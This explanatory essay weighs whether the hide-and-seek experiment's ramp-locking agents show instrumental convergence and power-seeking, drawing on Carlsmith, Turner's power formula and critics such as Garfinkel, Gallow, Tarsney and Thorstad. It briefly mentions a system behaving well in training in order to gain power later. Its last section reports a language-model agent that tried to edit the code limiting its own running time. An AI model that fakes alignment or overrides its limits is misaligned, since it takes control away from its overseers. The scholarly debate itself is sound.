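The hiders also learned to push ramps through the outer wall, which put them out of reach of both teams. An agent that needed a resource would be worse off if it were destroyed, but the hiders lost nothing when the ramps were gone. They may even have gained, since seekers can climb a locked ramp to start box surfing but cannot climb one that has left the arena. "Resource denial" therefore describes ramp defense better than "resource acquisition". The seekers came closer to acquiring resources, because they fetched ramps to climb and boxes to ride.

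Gaining power sometimes involves denying it to others, but not always. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that the group would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the order without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney expects one agent's power to come at least partly at the expense of others' when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves open exactly when an agent would have reason to disempower others. Hide-and-seek is an extreme case of conflicting goals, since each team's reward is the exact opposite of the other's.

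### A measure of power across many goals

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same means. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed an early version in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it. Bostrom's list of convergent means includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources.

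Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. (Alex Turner also wrote *Reward is not the optimization target*.) They define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

In the formula, s is the agent's situation, and R is a reward function, which gives every situation a score. V*(s, R) is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards if R were its goal, with later rewards discounted by the factor γ at each step. The formula subtracts R(s), the score for the current situation, because the agent gets that score whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns the total into a per-step average, since totals would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

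For example, suppose each situation's score is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end receives the same score forever, so its power is 1/2, the average score. An agent that can choose between two places and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

How much power a state gives depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only one rewards being in the dead end, the dead end has the most power. The hiders had a single reward function, and averaging over that alone measures only how well they can hide. To show that locked ramps give power in the intended sense, one would have to show that they help with many other goals.

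Suppose a ramp can end up in one of two places, and the hider's goal gives each place a random score between 0 and 1. If someone destroys the ramp, the hider gets a third random score instead.

| What happens to the ramp | Hider's average score |
|---|---|
| The hider decides where it goes | 2/3 |
| An agent with unrelated goals decides | 1/2 |
| An opponent with exactly opposite goals decides | 1/3 |
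| Someone destroys it | 1/2 |

Taking control of the ramp helps whenever another agent would otherwise decide how it is used. Control adds 1/6 if the other agent's goals are unrelated and 1/3 if they are opposed. Destroying the ramp helps only if the other agent's goals are opposed, and a hider alone in the arena would lose 1/6 by destroying it. Locking is a form of control because the hiders' team can unlock the ramp later, so it would help with a range of goals wherever other agents might interfere.

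This favors Carlsmith's reading, but the actual hiders both locked ramps and got rid of them, and their reward gave them no reason to keep a ramp available. Their behavior fits a narrow interest in stopping seekers at least as well as a general interest in control.

### How many goals the experiment sampled

The main game had two reward functions, one for hiding and one for seeking, and both teams learned to use the same boxes and ramps. This is much weaker evidence that different goals lead to the same means than it would be if the teams' goals were unrelated. Whatever lowers the hiders' reward raises the seekers' by the same amount, so if ramps matter to one team, they must matter to the other.

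The variant with food is a little more informative. Hiders still learned ramp defense when they could also earn reward by eating, so the strategy appeared under more than one reward scheme. But they could eat only while out of the seekers' sight, so the new reward, like the old one, depended on staying hidden.

Baker and colleagues rewarded some agents for reaching unfamiliar situations, a goal that involves no opponent. These agents moved boxes much less when they could earn the reward in other ways. This evidence is weak, but it does not suggest that agents in this simulator tend to take control of objects regardless of their goal.

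### Objections from the design of the game

In any contest with opposed rewards, good players take away what their opponents need. Ben Garfinkel notes in his 2021 answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* that a chess program will learn to protect its queen if it plays enough games, without needing to plan. Ramp defense could likewise be ordinary good play.

Carlsmith can accept this, because his argument requires only that control helps AI systems with their objectives, not that they have a special desire for power. He expects conflict to arise when a system pursues a goal that people would want to stop. But the rules of hide-and-seek create the conflict from the start. The game shows what training can produce once interests are opposed, and doesn't show how often the interests of AI systems and people would be opposed.

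The designers also gave the hiders a lock that opponents cannot undo and a head start of 96 steps, and did not penalize them for using either. Passwords and property rights similarly protect resources outside the game, so the lock alone isn't a serious problem for the comparison. The lack of a penalty, which Carlsmith acknowledges, matters more because developers of real systems would often have reason to discourage resource-seeking.

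Garfinkel illustrates how much this could matter with a toy car that learns from human feedback. On its first step, the car can turn its engine on or leave it off. Turning it on allows a huge number of possible journeys, while leaving it off allows only one, so a car with almost any goal about its movements would do better to turn it on. Yet if people consistently give negative feedback when the engine starts, the car will quickly learn to leave it off. Making the speed controls finer would multiply the possible journeys but not make the car any harder to train.

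The developers similarly penalized hiders in hide-and-seek for leaving the arena, although by one account they also enclosed it. A penalty for locking ramps might have prevented ramp defense just as easily.

Carlsmith finds the toy car useful, but he worries mainly about more capable systems that plan. Such a system might behave well during training because it expects to gain power later, and the feedback would then reinforce the reasoning behind its good behavior. The hiders' behavior can't settle this disagreement, because nobody penalized them for locking ramps and nobody knows whether they planned.

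Hiders also risk little when they deal with a ramp. They earn no reward during the preparation phase, so they give up only time they could have spent on the fort. The seekers cannot resist or retaliate, and a failed attempt is not punished. In contrast, an AI system that tried to take control of money or computers could lose a great deal if people caught it.

Carlsmith answers with a comparison to people. Most don't try to start a billion-dollar company, because the effort is too great for the likely return, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. On this view, power-seeking becomes more likely as the downsides of getting power shrink. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, warns against assuming that these downsides will be small for a very intelligent system. A downside is something the agent doesn't want, so any claim that the downsides are small is also a claim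 about the agent's desires.

The experiment has a small result on this point: the hiders gave up on the food when protecting it required a larger fort.

Finally, the hiders did what the designers rewarded them for. They may have done it in unexpected ways, but their goal, if they had one, was not a problem. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with misaligned power-seeking, in which a system gains power in unintended ways because something is wrong with its objectives. His example of a harmful, misaligned system that does *not* seek power is an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it serves. The hiders differ from both cases because they took control of objects without being misaligned.

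Control can be useful for both good and bad goals, so an example with a harmless goal can still illustrate how the incentive to gain control works. Hide-and-seek can reasonably serve as such an example, but it doesn't test the connection between misalignment and power-seeking.

### The dispute over the general thesis

Garfinkel, Gallow, Tarsney and the philosopher David Thorstad all question or qualify the general thesis. None of them discusses hide-and-seek, but their arguments are relevant to Carlsmith's use of the experiment, because his inference from one game to AI systems in general depends on the thesis.

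In his review for Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel calls the discussion of instrumental convergence and its significance the least convincing part of Carlsmith's argument. He accepts that for the vast majority of possible goals, the best course of action would involve harmful ways of gaining power. But he doubts that a system with somewhat wrong goals would therefore seek power in practice, because training could make it rate such actions very badly. He imagines trainers who consistently penalize a system for violence and for walking through one particular fire exit, but not for using any other fire exit. In a new building, the system might use fire exits against their wishes but still refuse to hurt anyone.

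Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes claims that are often combined in the instrumental convergence thesis. One is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. Another is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. A much stronger claim is that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In hide-and-seek, agents pursued something useful for one goal and had no competing values that might have restrained them. The experiment doesn't show how far other agents would go.

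Gallow tests the thesis with an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. When Sia chooses between two actions, it is as likely to prefer the first as the second. When it has more options or makes several decisions in a row, it tends to favor actions that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or lead to more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or staying alive.

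A bias towards more choices can even be dangerous for the agent. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Most available plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

Tarsney is more sympathetic. He defines power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes, and proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that strictly widens this range. But real options usually widen the range in some ways and narrow it in others.

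An example with ten possible outcomes illustrates his proof of this limit. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that wants to avoid only one outcome should take the first option, which guarantees success, because the second leaves a 1/12 chance of failure. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. Neither option therefore gives agents in general more power than the other.

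Locking a ramp is closer to preventing a bad outcome than to achieving a good one, so it suits a hider that does well as long as nobody gets into the fort. An agent trying to achieve something rare and difficult might have better uses for its time. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts behavior best when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and much less well in a world of many competing agents. The preparation phase resembles the first situation on a small scale, because the hiders have every object to themselves.

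Part of Thorstad's criticism concerns the theorems of Turner and colleagues, who prove that actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal for most reward functions. They define "most" by swapping a reward function's rewards between situations and comparing how many of the resulting versions favor each action. They also conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, much as the hiders seem to do in ramp defense.

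Thorstad replies that such counts are little evidence of how any given agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street far more than robbing her, and he isn't likely to rob her just because one could swap those values on paper. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Either agents would go there, which would make them easy to contain, or counting options is a poor way to predict what they would do.

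One advantage of hide-and-seek over these formal models is that its agents learned their behavior through training. However, because the designers chose the reward, the experiment doesn't address which goals an agent is likely to end up with. Carlsmith has since agreed that his discussion of instrumental convergence is among the weakest parts of his report. He still considers the thesis reasonable, but says that predicting harmful power-seeking also requires assessing more broadly how well people can control a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances.

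### Evidence from language-model agents

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the argument in four steps: some AI systems will become capable enough to pose an existential risk, some of these will develop goals that conflict with human goals, some will seek power to achieve them, and humanity will lose control of its future as a result. The empirical evidence was limited when the paper appeared. Hide-and-seek is relevant to the third step, but its agents are not the capable, misaligned systems described in the first two.

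That review predates the recent work on language-model agents. In 2025, 80,000 Hours described a model that tried to edit the code limiting its running time. This is closer to acquiring a resource than ramp defense is, because the model could use the extra time itself, even if there were no opponent to keep it from. A single incident cannot show how common such behavior is, so systematic measurements like those in *Instrumental Choices* are more useful.

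Researchers can also vary the goal in tests of this kind. They can give a language-model agent a new goal in one sentence, leave everything else the same, and see whether it still tries to gain the same resource. The hide-and-seek experiment could hardly do this, because researchers would have had to retrain the hiders with a different reward. A language-model agent can also be given a task it has never trained on, so that its behavior cannot be a habit formed over millions of attempts at that task.
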